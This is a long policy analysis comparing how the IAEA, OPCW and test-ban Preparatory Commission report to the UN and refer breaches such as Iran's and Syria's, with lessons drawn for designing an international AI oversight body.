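The OPCW's main regular report is its annual account of how members are implementing the Convention. The staff draft the report, the Executive Council considers it, and the Conference approves it. The UN Secretary-General then passes it to the General Assembly. Governments have two chances to change the text before the Assembly receives it, first in the Council and then in the Conference.

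These steps take time. The Conference did not approve the report for 1997 until 20 November 1998, almost eleven months after the year ended. The Assembly can learn from such a report how the Convention is working, but a report this slow is poorly suited to urgent warnings.

In the resolution approving the agreement, the UN General Assembly also put cooperation with the OPCW on the provisional agenda of its next session and later ones. This gave UN members a regular chance to question the OPCW's work, even though the agreement set no date for a report.

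The Security Council can ask the OPCW to report more often. In 2013 it requested monthly reports on the elimination of Syria's chemical weapons, and the OPCW's Director-General sent them through the UN Secretary-General.

### Could an accused state's allies weaken the reports?

One danger of member control is that a suspected state will have allies on the Executive Council. The Convention requires two-thirds of all Council members, or 28 of 41, to decide a matter of substance. Fourteen governments can therefore block a mandate by voting against it or abstaining, and where members insist on consensus, one may be able to. An ally can also delay or weaken a report without blocking it, by asking for more consultations or offering its support in return for removing the state's name.

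The OPCW's early record makes this worry reasonable. In November 1998 the Conference asked the Council to prepare a format for reporting inspection results to the Council. In April 2000, after repeated consultations, members still could not agree on one. If governments took that long to decide what they would tell each other, a disputed report to the UN could easily stall. Indecision also put the staff in a difficult position. Bustani complained to the Conference in 1999 that the Council's failure to decide had forced him to act without political guidance, and that he was then accused of exceeding his authority.

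Defenders of member control can point to a case in which governments allowed embarrassing information to be published. Many members were late with their initial declarations, the lists of sites and activities on which inspections depend. In 1998 the Council authorized the staff to name the members that had not met their obligations, although two Council members were themselves late. The Director-General's report to the 1999 Conference named 29 states that had submitted no initial declaration. By May 2000, after visits from OPCW staff and pressure from other governments, members had submitted every declaration then due.

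That case is only partly reassuring. The list did not include the United States, which had made some declarations but was two years late in declaring its chemical industry. A missing declaration is also much less serious than a suspected weapons programme, and allies would have more reason to protect a government suspected of running one.

A case can reach the UN without going through the OPCW's Executive Council. Any UN member can bring a dispute or a threat to the peace before the Security Council under the Charter, and Article II.2 of the OPCW agreement provides a separate route for grave cases. States on the Executive Council that are friendly to the accused can delay a regular report, but they cannot keep the matter from the UN. They can, however, deprive the UN of the inspectors' account, leaving other governments to rely on national intelligence that the accused state will dispute.

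Members can also loosen their control without renegotiating the agreement, because the Council can mandate fuller reports. In December 2000 an editorial in The CBW Conventions Bulletin predicted that governments would worry less about verification as they gained experience of the inspectors. Article IV.1 allows fuller reporting if that happens, but it also lets the Council reduce reporting if trust declines.

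The danger would be greater for an AI body with a small council. On a council of nine that decided by two-thirds, four governments could block a report, and a state that is home to the largest AI companies might find three partners without much trouble. The founders could reduce this risk by requiring an annual report in the founding treaty, as the IAEA's founders did, and specifying its minimum contents. Governments would still control the release of confidential findings, but they could not prevent the UN from receiving a basic account of the body's work.

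## The case for a light tie: the test-ban Preparatory Commission

The test-ban Preparatory Commission has fewer obligations under its agreement with the UN than the IAEA and OPCW have under theirs. The agreement sets no schedule for reports, and none of its articles mentions the Security Council or a breach of the treaty. It reflects the view that a technical body should take measurements and send them to every member state, leaving governments to decide what happened and whether to take the matter to the UN.

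### Who judges what the instruments record

The *Protocol to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* provides for 170 seismic stations, 80 stations that sample the air for radioactive material, 60 that record low-frequency sound and 11 that monitor the oceans. Laboratories bring the total to 337 facilities, and the Commission had certified 307 of them by February 2026. Host states own and operate the stations.

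Computers at the International Data Centre turn the signals into lists of events, which analysts review. The Centre also screens out events that look natural, or man-made but not nuclear. Under the Protocol, its products are "without prejudice to final judgements with regard to the nature of any event", which remain the responsibility of states. The Centre can therefore report that a signal looks like an earthquake, but it does not declare that a country has tested a bomb. A government can ask the Centre's experts to help identify the source of a particular event, but the result counts as that government's own product, although every other party may see it.

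The *1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (Centre for International Law, 1996) entitles every party to equal access to all the data, raw and processed. Until the treaty is in force, the Commission sends the data to the signatories, which numbered 187 in February 2026.

Supporters of this arrangement can argue that governments with the same records can check one another's conclusions. A body that accuses nobody also gives countries less reason to shut down the stations they host. And because every signatory receives the data, a Security Council veto cannot suppress them.

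The main weakness is that some states are better able to judge than others. FAS's *Article IV*, an American analysis of the treaty's verification rules, describes a dispute over whether national intelligence could justify a request for an inspection. Some governments objected because they thought the states with the most intelligence would use it in a discriminatory way. The United States insisted that it be allowed, and the treaty allows it. The Centre's free technical help lets a small state make better use of the network's data, but does not give it other sources of intelligence, such as spy satellites.

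### What the agreement requires

Article I.1 of the UN General Assembly's *Agreement to regulate the relationship* (2000) recognizes the Commission as "an entity in working relationship with the United Nations" but does not call it autonomous or independent. The omission makes little practical difference, because the signatories alone appoint the Commission's Executive Secretary and vote on its decisions.

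The Commission's description of itself on the day the agreement was signed was bolder. CTBTO's *The Preparatory Commission and the United Nations conclude an agreement* called it an "autonomous international organization" and "not part of the United Nations system". The release also said that the UN had never before made a relationship agreement with a body set up to prepare for another organization.

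Under Article IV.1, the Commission must keep the UN informed of its activities, but it "may submit" reports to the UN's principal organs, regularly or as needed. This gives it more freedom than the IAEA, which must report to every regular session of the General Assembly. Unlike the OPCW agreement, the article does not make reports depend on a mandate from a smaller council of governments. In 2000 the Executive Secretary kept the UN informed through a yearly speech to the Assembly's First Committee. The Commission's head still speaks at the UN. *High-Level Meeting of the General Assembly* (Floyd, 2026) is his 31 August address to governments there on the history of nuclear testing.

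The Security Council can still obtain the Commission's help. Article II.3 requires the Commission, within its competence and the terms of the treaty, to give the UN the information and assistance it needs for its work under the Charter, without specifying which UN organ may ask. The IAEA owes the corresponding duty only to the Security Council, and the OPCW owes it to the Council and the General Assembly, so in this respect the Commission's duty is the widest of the three. The Commission can also propose agenda items to any principal organ through the Secretary-General.

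Article II.2 picks out two parts of the treaty on which the UN and the Commission must cooperate, and both concern bringing it into operation:

- **The first Conference of the States Parties.** The Secretary-General must convene it within 30 days of the treaty's entry into force.
- **Conferences on speeding up ratification.** The Secretary-General convenes these when a majority of the states that have ratified ask for one. They decide by consensus and cannot make any state ratify.

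The corresponding list in the OPCW agreement begins with grave cases that the OPCW must bring to the General Assembly and the Security Council. The Commission's agreement imposes no such duties, which probably helps explain why it was concluded quickly. On 6 December 1999 the Assembly asked the Secretary-General to arrange it, and it was in force by 15 June 2000. For the OPCW, more than three years passed between the same request and a signature.

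### North Korea's tests, 2006–2017

North Korea announced its first nuclear test on 9 October 2006. Fewer than 60 per cent of the monitoring stations were contributing data at the time, but more than ten of the main seismic stations detected the event. It appeared on the automatic list that the Centre issues within two hours, with an estimated location area of nearly 2,500 square kilometres. According to CTBTO's *Verification science*, the staff decided to issue their reviewed bulletin early because the signatories were so interested. CTBTO's *2006 DPRK Announced Nuclear Test* reports that analysis narrowed the area to less than 1,000 square kilometres.

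The staff briefed the signatories that day and again on 13 October, when the Commission held a special session. At that session, many governments expressed "deep concern and regret" and thanked the staff for the data, but CTBTO (2006) mentions no decision to refer the case to the UN. Governments took the case to the Security Council themselves, which condemned the test as a clear threat to international peace and security.

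The Commission's chairperson and Executive Secretary went beyond presenting data and called North Korea's test an action against "the letter and the spirit" of the treaty, the CTBTO reported afterwards. But North Korea had already announced the test, so they did not have to decide whether one had taken place.

The second test took place on 25 May 2009. At 02:24 GMT, the Commission sent signatories a first estimate of the test's location, magnitude, depth and time. It updated the figures within two hours and again within four, and held a briefing that morning, according to a CTBTO release in Scoop's *Analysis Of The Announced DPRK Nuclear Test*. The early data narrowed the location to 860 square kilometres. That was already precise enough to support a request for an inspection, which the treaty limits to 1,000 square kilometres, as another release noted in Scoop's *Initial Findings On The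 DPRK's Announced Test*. But no government could request an inspection because the treaty was not in force.

The network detected all six tests that North Korea declared between 2006 and 2017. These cases show that governments can act on a technical body's data without a formal referral from it. They were easy cases, though, because North Korea announced the tests.

### The allegations of 2025 and 2026

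In late 2025, President Trump accused Russia and China of conducting nuclear tests and said he had told the Defense Department to begin testing "on an equal basis", according to AM 920 The Answer's *Head of organization overseeing nuclear test ban treaty issues warning*. On 30 October the Commission's Executive Secretary, Robert Floyd, responded to "recent public remarks" about testing without naming any country. He said that the network would detect any nuclear weapon test anywhere, and that the Commission was ready to give the data to the signatories (Floyd 2025, *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO*).

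The United States later claimed, more specifically, that China had carried out a nuclear explosion on 22 June 2020 and hidden it by decoupling. Decoupling muffles the seismic signal, usually by setting off the device in a large underground cavity. China called the allegation "outright lies", according to a 2026 brief by Deep Cuts, an arms-control expert group.

Floyd answered journalists' questions about the claim twice in February 2026. On 6 February, he said that the network had detected no event consistent with a nuclear test at that time, and that more detailed analysis had not changed this (Floyd, 2026, *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO*). He also gave the network's detection limit, which his October statement had left out. It can detect nuclear tests of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, roughly 3 per cent of the Hiroshima bomb's yield.

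On 17 February, Floyd (2026) added that the network had recorded two very small seismic events that day, 12 seconds apart. Both were far below the 500-tonne level. The data alone could not establish their cause with confidence, so they could not settle the matter either way, although a reader could have taken the first statement as clearing China.

These statements went to the press as well as to governments, so in practice the Commission does more than supply data. Rudaw reported that in April 2026 Floyd also rejected social-media claims that two seismic events in Iran in late 2024 had been secret nuclear tests. Such comments are close to the screening that the Protocol already assigns to the Data Centre. Announcing that China had tested a weapon would have been different, because the Protocol leaves that judgement to states.

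The network's data could not confirm the American claim. Under the light tie, other governments had to weigh that claim against China's denial, and those without intelligence of their own had little other evidence. A closer tie to the UN would not have resolved the dispute. The Security Council could already ask for the Commission's data, and regular reports would only have given it the same two faint signals. It was also unlikely to act, since both the United States and China have a veto. An inspection might have produced new evidence, but as Floyd pointed out, the treaty's means of dealing with disputed claims are unavailable until it enters into force.

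### What would change if the treaty took effect

Once the treaty is in force, any party can ask another to explain a suspicious event, and that party must answer within 48 hours. It can also request an on-site inspection, based on data from the network, its own intelligence or both. An Executive Council of 51 states then has 96 hours to decide. Approval requires at least 30 votes, and no state has a veto. Inspectors must arrive within six days of the request.

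Even these powers might have worked imperfectly in the Chinese case. Floyd's published coordinates put the two events about 59 kilometres apart, but an inspection area may not extend more than 50 kilometres in any direction, and a state does not have to accept two inspections at once. The requesting government would probably have had to choose one location. The estimated positions of such small events may also be inaccurate.

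The Executive Council, made up of member governments, would review the inspectors' report and consider whether a state had broken the treaty. Either the Council or the Conference of the States Parties could then respond, including by bringing the case to the UN under Article V.

The permanent organization would need a fuller agreement with the UN than the 2000 agreement, which has no provision for referring a breach. The treaty also requires an agreement that lets the organization seek advisory opinions from the International Court of Justice.

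For now, the Commission can only rehearse inspections. In November 2026 about 250 experts from more than 60 countries took part in an exercise in Namibia, with separate teams playing the inspectors, the inspected state and the states that had asked for the inspection. Floyd told Kommersant that Russian experts took part (*Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям*, 2026).

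### Starting before the treaty is in force

The Commission's history is useful to anyone planning an organization whose treaty may take years to enter into force. The signatories passed a resolution that gave the Commission legal standing, a budget and a staff. The relationship agreement then gave its officials the right to use the UN laissez-passer, a travel document, in countries that recognize it. The Commission considered this particularly important for its work around the world. According to CTBTO (2000), it could also take part in UN meetings in the same capacity as the IAEA and the World Trade Organization, but neither the resolution nor the agreement gave it any power to enforce the test ban.

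The states that sign an AI agreement could set up a preparatory commission in the same way, to train inspectors and test monitoring equipment while governments ratify. But it would probably achieve less than the test-ban commission before the agreement took effect. Seismic stations abroad can detect an explosion in a country that has never signed the test-ban treaty, as they did with North Korea. Much of the evidence about advanced AI is inside companies and data centres, so the commission would need companies' voluntary cooperation until the agreement gave it rights of access.

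A light agreement suits a body at that stage, because nobody yet knows which breaches it will be able to prove. Its founders should expect to negotiate fuller terms later, but this may take a long time, as the test-ban Commission has waited thirty years for its treaty to enter into force.

### The three agreements side by side

| Clause | IAEA, 1957 | OPCW, signed 2000 | Test-ban Commission, 2000 |
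|---|---|---|---|
| Status | I.1–2: "under the aegis"; "autonomous" | I.2: "independent, autonomous" | I.1: "entity in working relationship" |
| UN policies | I.4: "in conformity with"; disarmament | I.4: "due regard"; disarmament | I.3: "due regard"; Charter purposes and principles |
| Routine reporting | III.1: every regular Assembly session | IV.1: "as duly mandated by the Executive Council" | IV.1: "may submit" |
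| Referral of breaches | III.2: Security Council and Assembly | II.2(a)–(b): Assembly and Security Council | None |
| Information and assistance on request | IX: Security Council | II.3: Assembly and Security Council | II.3: United Nations |
| Confidentiality | II: subject to IX | XIII: subject to II.1 and II.3 | XIII: subject to II.1 and II.3 |
| UN resolutions | V: "shall consider" | VIII: pass to relevant organs | V: pass to Commission |
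| Agenda items from the UN | VIII.1: provisional agenda | VI.1: "bring … to the attention" | VI.1: "bring … to the attention" |
| Head at the Security Council | VII.2: by invitation | V.2: by invitation; Executive Council mandate | III.2: by invitation |
| International Court of Justice | X: opinions and information | VII: opinions through Assembly; information | VIII: information only |
| Budget | XVI.3: sent for Assembly's comments | XI.3: UN standard practices | XI.3: UN standard practices |
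| UN travel documents | XIX.1: yes | IX: yes | IX: yes |
| Amendment | XXIII: Assembly and General Conference | XV: mutual consent; written notifications | XVI: Assembly and Commission |

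## Who decides that a breach goes to the Security Council

A referral formally brings a suspected or established breach before the Security Council or the General Assembly. At the IAEA, the OPCW and the future test-ban organization, governments decide whether to make one. Neither the inspectors nor the head of the staff can make one alone. The three bodies differ in what the governments must conclude first, how many must agree, and whether a referral is then mandatory.

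### What the texts require

| | IAEA | OPCW | Test-ban organization, once its treaty is in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who refers | Board of Governors | Executive Council or Conference | Conference, or Executive Council if the case is urgent |
| Verb | "Shall report" | "Shall … be brought" | "May bring" |
| Condition | The Board finds non-compliance | "Particular gravity and urgency" for the Council, "particular gravity" for the Conference | None for the Conference |
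| Recipient | All IAEA members, Security Council, General Assembly | General Assembly and Security Council, through the Secretary-General | The United Nations |
| Votes needed | Majority of those voting | Council: two-thirds of all its members. Conference: two-thirds of those voting | Council: two-thirds of all its members. Conference: two-thirds of those voting |

Under Article XII.C of the IAEA Statute, inspectors report any non-compliance to the Director General, who must pass the report to the Board. The Board calls on the state to remedy at once any non-compliance "which it finds to have occurred", and must report that non-compliance to the Security Council. Article III.2 of the relationship agreement repeats the duty to report.

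The IAEA's General Conference, the yearly meeting of all members, approves the Agency's reports to the UN, but the Statute exempts reports of non-compliance. The 35 governments on the Board can therefore refer a case to the Security Council without waiting for the Conference to meet.

The Agency has a separate duty to notify the Security Council of questions within the Council's competence, even if there has been no breach. Someone has to decide that such a question has arisen, and in the Iranian case the Board has done so.

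In May 1957 France's delegate wanted the relationship agreement to avoid saying which part of the Agency would report. He said it might be the General Conference or the Board, as the Statute provided. According to the UN record, Hammarskjöld considered this an internal matter for the states setting up the Agency. Because the final text names no organ, members could amend the Statute to give the task to another organ without also needing the UN's consent to change the agreement.

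The OPCW's agreement, which the UN General Assembly approved in 2001, names the organs that refer cases to the UN. Under Article II.2(a), the Executive Council must bring cases of "particular gravity" and urgency directly to the UN. Under Article II.2(b), the Conference of the States Parties must bring cases of particular gravity. Both must include the relevant information and conclusions. Neither the agreement nor the Chemical Weapons Convention defines "particular gravity", so governments are obliged to refer a case only after they have judged it to be grave. They can keep a breach they judge less serious within the OPCW.

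Article V of the test-ban treaty leaves more to governments. Even if inspectors proved that a state had exploded a nuclear weapon, the Conference and the Executive Council would have no duty to tell the UN. The Executive Council would need 34 of its 51 votes to refer an urgent case, four more than it needs to approve an inspection. Eighteen governments could therefore block the Executive Council from referring an inspection's findings, even if they had let the inspection go ahead, although the Conference could still refer them.

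### A duty that depends on a finding

The IAEA's Board must report any non-compliance it finds, which makes its rule look the strictest, but the Statute sets no deadline for a finding and no standard of proof. If the Board examines a breach and declines to call it non-compliance, it has no duty to report it.

In 2004 South Korea disclosed that its scientists had enriched a small amount of uranium in 2000 without declaring it. The Agency also established that South Korean scientists had separated less than a gram of plutonium in the early 1980s. In November 2004 the Board shared the Director General's "serious concern" but made no finding, noting that the quantities were small and South Korea was cooperating. In early 2005 the Agency reported that Egypt had failed to declare nuclear material and experiments. The Board again made no finding, and neither case went to the Security Council.

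Romania's case was similar, but the Board treated it differently. In 1992 the country's new government asked the Agency to investigate the nuclear work of the Ceaușescu regime. Inspectors learned that scientists had secretly separated about 100 milligrams of plutonium in 1985, less than South Korea had separated. The Board reported Romania to the Security Council for information. Neither the amount of material nor the state's cooperation explains why Romania's case went to the Council and South Korea's did not. One likely reason is that reporting Romania embarrassed only its former rulers, while South Korea's government still had to account for its own scientists' work.

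### The Board's decisions from 1991 to 2011

The Board found Iraq in non-compliance on 18 July 1991, after inspections following the Gulf War revealed a secret programme to enrich uranium. The Security Council had ordered those inspections, so the Board's report did not bring the Council a new case. Since 1993, the Board has decided the main cases as follows.

| Date | State | Decision | For–against–abstaining |
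|---|---|---|---|
| 1 April 1993 | North Korea | Found non-compliance and reported it | 28–2–4 |
| 12 February 2003 | North Korea | Found further non-compliance and reported it | 31–0–2 |
| 10 March 2004 | Libya | Found non-compliance and reported it for information | No vote |
| 24 September 2005 | Iran | Found non-compliance, left the report for later | 22–1–12 |
| 4 February 2006 | Iran | Reported the case | 27–3–5 |
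| 9 June 2011 | Syria | Found non-compliance and reported it | 17–6–11 |
| 12 June 2025 | Iran | Found non-compliance, left the report for later | 19–3–11 |
| 10 June 2026 | Iran | Recalled the finding, again left the report for later | 21–3–10 |
| 9 September 2026 | Iran | Reported the case | 23–3–8 |

The Board acted quickly against North Korea in 1993. On 25 February it gave the country a month to admit inspectors to two suspected waste sites. North Korea announced on 12 March that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the Board reported the country to the Security Council less than three weeks later.

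After Libya revealed and renounced its weapons programme, the IAEA Board found it in non-compliance but praised its cooperation in the same resolution. A report to the Security Council therefore need not be a request for punishment.

In Iran's case, governments delayed both the finding of non-compliance and the report to the Security Council. By November 2003 the Director General had described many failures to declare nuclear material and activities, and the Board deplored Iran's "breaches". But the Board did not use the term "non-compliance" for almost two more years, while France, Germany and the United Kingdom negotiated with Tehran. It made that finding in September 2005 and waited four months before reporting the case.

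The Board can find a state in breach without being certain, as it did with Syria. Israel destroyed a building at Dair Alzour in 2007, and in May 2011 the Agency concluded that the building was "very likely" a nuclear reactor that Syria should have declared. The Board found Syria in breach on that basis, although inspectors had never examined a working reactor there.

### Iran, 2025–2026

The second Iranian case began when inspectors found uranium particles at places Iran had not declared. In June 2020 the Board voted 25 to 2, with 7 abstentions, to call on Iran to cooperate, according to the IAEA. Four more resolutions followed before the finding of 12 June 2025. Russia, China and Burkina Faso voted against that finding, MyJoyOnline reported.

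In that resolution, the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), the Board found that Iran's failures to cooperate over undeclared material constituted non-compliance. It also found that the Agency's inability to confirm that Iran's programme was peaceful raised questions within the Security Council's competence. These findings gave the Board grounds for both the report and the notification, but it sent neither. It said only that it would address the notification and the report's "timing and content".

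Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States soon joined. Iran then kept inspectors away from the damaged sites. The Board met in September and November 2025 and in March and June 2026 without reporting the case to the Security Council. In November it demanded information about the bombed sites and the enriched uranium, by 19 votes to 3 with 12 abstentions, according to JURIST's *International Atomic Energy Agency demands Iran disclose nuclear status* (2025). In June 2026 it said it "will stand ready" to take up the report, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions of United Nations* (2026).

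The IAEA Board voted to report Iran to the Security Council on 9 September 2026, 454 days after the finding. The Board asked the Director General to report the resolution and the earlier ones to all IAEA members, the Security Council and the General Assembly, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*. Russia, China and Niger voted against. Russia and China could not stop the report because they have vetoes in the Security Council but not on the Board.

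In a joint statement to the Board, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (UK Government, 2026), France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States called reporting "a mandatory obligation" and said that the Board had repeatedly "deferred" it. The same four states had proposed the June 2025 resolution that first put it off. Farrey (2026) delivered another of their joint statements, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran*, in which they called the postponement an act of "patience and prudence".

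The Statute gives little support for so long a delay. Article XII.C allows a state "a reasonable time" to correct a breach before the Board may cut off assistance or demand the return of materials. But the duty to report, which comes earlier in the paragraph, has no waiting period.

Defenders of the delay have a better argument from Iran's safeguards agreement, which follows the model for members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Under Article 19, if the Agency cannot verify that a state has diverted no nuclear material, the Board "may" report the case and must give the state every reasonable opportunity to reassure the Board. However, the Board had also found non-compliance under the Statute, which says that the Board "shall" report it.

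Iran disputed the finding itself. Its ambassador, Najafi (2026), argued in *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement* that Article XII.C requires credible and verifiable evidence of a breach, and that the Agency had never verified that Iran diverted any material. The article covers breaches of a state's safeguards conditions in general, and the Board had relied on Iran's failure to cooperate, not on proof of diversion. But because the article sets no standard of proof, Iran could present the finding as a political choice. China and Russia joined Iran in stating that the report "lacks a legal basis", according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026).

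The Security Council had information on Iran during the delay because the Director General was already sending it reports under earlier Council resolutions that had come back into force in 2025. The September decision added the Board's formal judgement that Iran had broken its safeguards agreement. The Board also told him to keep sending the Council his quarterly reports, according to bne IntelliNews' *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council* (2026).

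At the Board's next quarterly meeting, in November, the four sponsors again pressed Iran to let inspectors return. Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, reported that the previous quarter's only inspections were at the undamaged Bushehr power plant.

### How the voting rule changes the outcome

Abstentions do not count when the IAEA's Board votes. In 2011 only 17 of its 35 members supported the resolution on Syria, but it passed because six opposed it. In the OPCW's Executive Council, an abstention has the same effect as a vote against.

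Under the OPCW's two-thirds rule, the IAEA's Board would need 24 votes. The reports on North Korea and the 2006 report on Iran would have passed. The 2005 and 2025 findings on Iran and the case against Syria would have failed, and the report of September 2026 would have fallen one vote short. Some governments that abstained might have voted yes if their votes had been needed. Even so, the required majority probably matters more than the choice between "shall" and "may".

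A low threshold also has a drawback, because a finding that passes by 17 votes is easier to dismiss than one that passes by 31. Iran's foreign ministry denied that the September resolution expressed an international consensus, pointing out that about a third of the Board had opposed it or withheld support.

### Whether the OPCW has used its gravity clauses

Syria is the OPCW's most serious case of non-compliance, but neither the Executive Council nor the Conference appears to have formally referred it to the UN under the gravity clauses. They had little need to, because the Security Council was already receiving monthly reports on Syria's chemical weapons.

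The governments used other powers instead. In July 2020 the Executive Council asked Syria to declare, within 90 days, its remaining chemical weapons and the sites behind an attack in 2017. The decision needed 28 votes and received 29, with 3 against and 9 abstentions. Syria did not comply, and in April 2021 the Conference suspended its right to vote, by 87 to 15 with 34 abstentions. If the Council had proposed a formal referral in 2020, it could have failed if two of the 29 supporters had abstained.

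OPCW members have also disagreed about who may establish that a state is responsible for a breach. The Security Council and the OPCW jointly investigated chemical attacks in Syria until Russia vetoed an extension in October 2017. In June 2018 the OPCW's Conference voted by 82 to 24 to have OPCW staff identify the perpetrators. Russia objected that only the Security Council could assign responsibility.

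Orakhelashvili (2020), in *The Attribution Decision Adopted by the OPCW's Conference of States Parties*, rejects Russia's broadest claim, because identifying a culprit is not the same as using force or sanctions. But he argues that the Conference exceeded its powers. Under the Convention, staff who cannot resolve a doubt about a state's compliance by consulting that state must take it to the Executive Council, so in his view the Conference could not hand the judgement back to the staff.

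His reading is strict, since the Convention also lets the Conference and the Council delegate functions to the staff. Still, the dispute shows that if the founders of an AI body want inspectors to name the state or company responsible for a breach, they should give them that power in the founding treaty. Otherwise the accused can challenge the inspectors' authority as well as their evidence.

### The case for automatic reporting

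Governments could remove much of this discretion by writing fixed criteria into a founding treaty. The staff would have to report a case to the Security Council, without a vote, whenever a listed event occurred. One such event might be a refusal to admit inspectors to a declared site for 90 days.

Under that rule, the IAEA would have reported Iran's refusal in the autumn of 2025, about a year before the Board acted. The Board gained little by waiting. In their September 2026 statement, the four sponsors said that the extra time had not improved Iran's cooperation and that Iran had allowed no inspections in the latest reporting period.

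Fixed criteria would also treat similar breaches alike. A rule requiring a report on any undeclared separation of plutonium would have covered both Romania and South Korea. Governments could no longer protect a friendly state by avoiding the word "non-compliance", and a small state on the Board would not have to choose publicly between a powerful accuser and the powerful state it accused. If every breach of a certain kind led to a report, a report would also be less of an accusation, as the report on Libya was.

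Australia made a related argument before the finding of June 2025. In a statement published by its embassy and UN mission in Vienna, it said the Board would undermine its own role in the non-proliferation system if it failed to act on prolonged and serious non-compliance. Australia was asking the Board to use its judgement, but the argument also supports a fixed rule, because a state that expects the Board to hesitate has less reason to fear being reported.

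### The case for the Board's judgement

The war in Iran also shows a possible weakness of a fixed rule, because a 90-day clock would have started while the country was under attack. Najafi pointed out that the Agency had itself withdrawn its inspectors for safety reasons, and argued that Iran could not safely admit them while the threat of attack continued. The sponsors replied that the Agency now saw no technical or safety reason to stay away. A board can weigh such claims, but a fixed rule would need an exception for danger, and somebody would have to decide when it applied.

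Discretion also leaves room for a state to correct its mistakes. South Korea and Egypt cooperated with the Agency without being referred to the Security Council. If any admission led straight to the Council, a government that discovered an old violation might prefer to hide it. Automatic referral could also cause minor cases to crowd out serious ones, because a country with many nuclear sites will sometimes make errors in its records.

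Automatic reporting would also leave the decision open to political pressure, which would shift from the governments that vote to the officials who certify that an event has occurred. Iran already accuses the IAEA's staff of "politically influenced reporting", even though the Board makes the findings. An official whose certification alone sent a case to the Security Council would face much more of this pressure, and would have no majority of governments to share the responsibility.

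As a compromise, the staff could automatically report facts to the Council, while the member-state organ kept the power to decide whether they amounted to a breach. For example, the staff would send a short notice if inspectors had been unable to enter a site for 90 days. Governments could still delay a finding of breach, but the Council would already have the facts. The IAEA's experience suggests this is workable, since the Council received the Director General's reports on Iran for months before the Board formally referred the case.

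### What evidence would settle the question

The existing cases don't show whether prompt reporting works better than waiting. Romania, Libya, South Korea and Egypt were all cooperating by the time the Board decided whether to report them, and it reported only the first two. North Korea and Syria resisted after prompt reports, and Iran resisted while the Board delayed reporting it. In each case, the government's aims seem to have mattered more than the Board's timing.

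On 9 September 2026, the same day it reported Iran to the Security Council, the IAEA Board unanimously closed the Syrian case. According to Anadolu Ajansı's *UAEA Yönetim Kurulu, Esed rejimi döneminden kalan Suriye'nin nükleer dosyasını kapattı*, the resolution recorded that Syria's new government had given the Agency the information and access it needed, and that Syria had remedied the breaches found in 2011. The Board had reported those breaches to the Security Council that year, but the report had not brought Syria into compliance by the time the Assad regime fell thirteen years later.

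Better evidence could come from three comparisons:

- **Accuracy.** If the staff's early warnings nearly always prove correct, a board vote adds delay without preventing many mistakes. If a fair number have innocent explanations, the vote is worth keeping. Closed cases such as Syria's offer a way to check.
- **Behaviour before a deadline.** Automatic reporting should lead some states to restore access just before the time runs out. North Korea's reaction to its one-month deadline in 1993 is a bad sign, but it is a single case.
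- **Voluntary disclosure.** If states admit fewer past violations after the Board reports a country that came forward, automatic reporting discourages honesty. The Board's report on Libya in March 2004 did not stop South Korea from disclosing its experiments that August.

For an AI body, who decides may depend on the kind of breach. Inspectors can count the days since a state closed a declared data centre to them, or the registered chips that are missing, so these breaches suit automatic notice to the Security Council. Determining whether a company trained a model beyond an agreed limit may depend on disputed estimates of computing power or on tests of what the model can do. An automatic rule would be more likely to produce false alarms in such cases, and governments would have better reason to insist on a vote.

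## Whether the UN can demand information given in confidence

When member governments refer a case to the UN, they choose what evidence to send with it. The Security Council may want more, such as photographs from inside a reactor or a chemical company's production records. All three relationship agreements let the organization withhold confidential information, but under each agreement certain UN requests override that right.

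These exceptions matter because a government that expects its secrets to reach a rival will show inspectors as little as it can. Companies are even more exposed, because they are not parties to the treaty and have no vote on who receives their records.

OPCW members were already worried about leaks while the agreement was under negotiation. In late 1999, auditors reported on the security of the electronic system where staff kept verification documents. The OPCW reported that its Executive Council expressed "grave concern" and wanted the system to pass its audit by 1 April 2000. If it failed, the Council thought it might have to meet urgently to decide what to do with the confidential information already stored there. That April, according to the OPCW, some governments wanted staff to get a state's express consent before loading its declarations onto the secure network. The governments' own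 precautions were also unclear, since a year earlier only 31 of 121 members had told the OPCW how they handled the confidential information it sent them.

Pugwash's *Noordwijk meeting on CWC Implementation* (1998), the record of a workshop run by an international network of scientists, describes confidentiality and transparency as opposite ends of a scale. Participants thought the OPCW could adjust the balance as it gained experience. A relationship agreement makes part of that balance harder to adjust, because the organization cannot change the agreement without the UN's consent.

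### The IAEA's clause

Under Article II of the 1957 agreement, the Agency may withhold information if it judges that supplying it would break the confidence of a member or anyone else who provided it, including a company. But the text printed by the IAEA makes this right "subject to the provisions of Article IX", so Article IX prevails if the two conflict. Article IX obliges the Agency to give the Security Council, on request, the information the Council needs to maintain or restore peace.

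If a company gave the Agency drawings of its centrifuges in confidence, the Agency could refuse to give them to the General Assembly merely because they were confidential. It could not refuse the Security Council on that ground alone if the Council asked for them to trace a smuggling network.

Article IX requires the request to come from the Council as a whole, so a letter from one member does not count. The Council must also need the information for its work on peace and security, but the agreement does not specify who decides what the Council needs. The Council would probably insist on its own judgement, but the Agency could reply that a summary was enough.

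The words "subject to the provisions of Article IX" came from the Agency's side of the negotiations. Bernardes, who presented the case of the states setting up the Agency, proposed them on 29 May 1957 to clarify the text. The committee agreed, and the United Nations recorded no discussion. The addition also changed the substance of the text, because without it the Agency could have cited Article II to refuse even the Security Council. Perhaps everyone present already assumed that the Council would take precedence.

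At the same meeting, the committee narrowed Article IX at Bernardes's suggestion. The draft had covered information needed "with regard to" peace and security. The new wording covered only information that the Council needs "in the exercise of its responsibility for" peace and security.

### What the IAEA promised inspected states

The IAEA's model safeguards agreement, which the Board of Governors approved in 1971 for members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, contains a stricter promise. Paragraph 5 bars the Agency from communicating what it learns to "any State, organization or person", with exceptions that do not include the Security Council. The Agency may give specific information to the Board and to staff who need it for their work, and it may publish summaries of the nuclear material under safeguards if the Board decides to and the states concerned agree.

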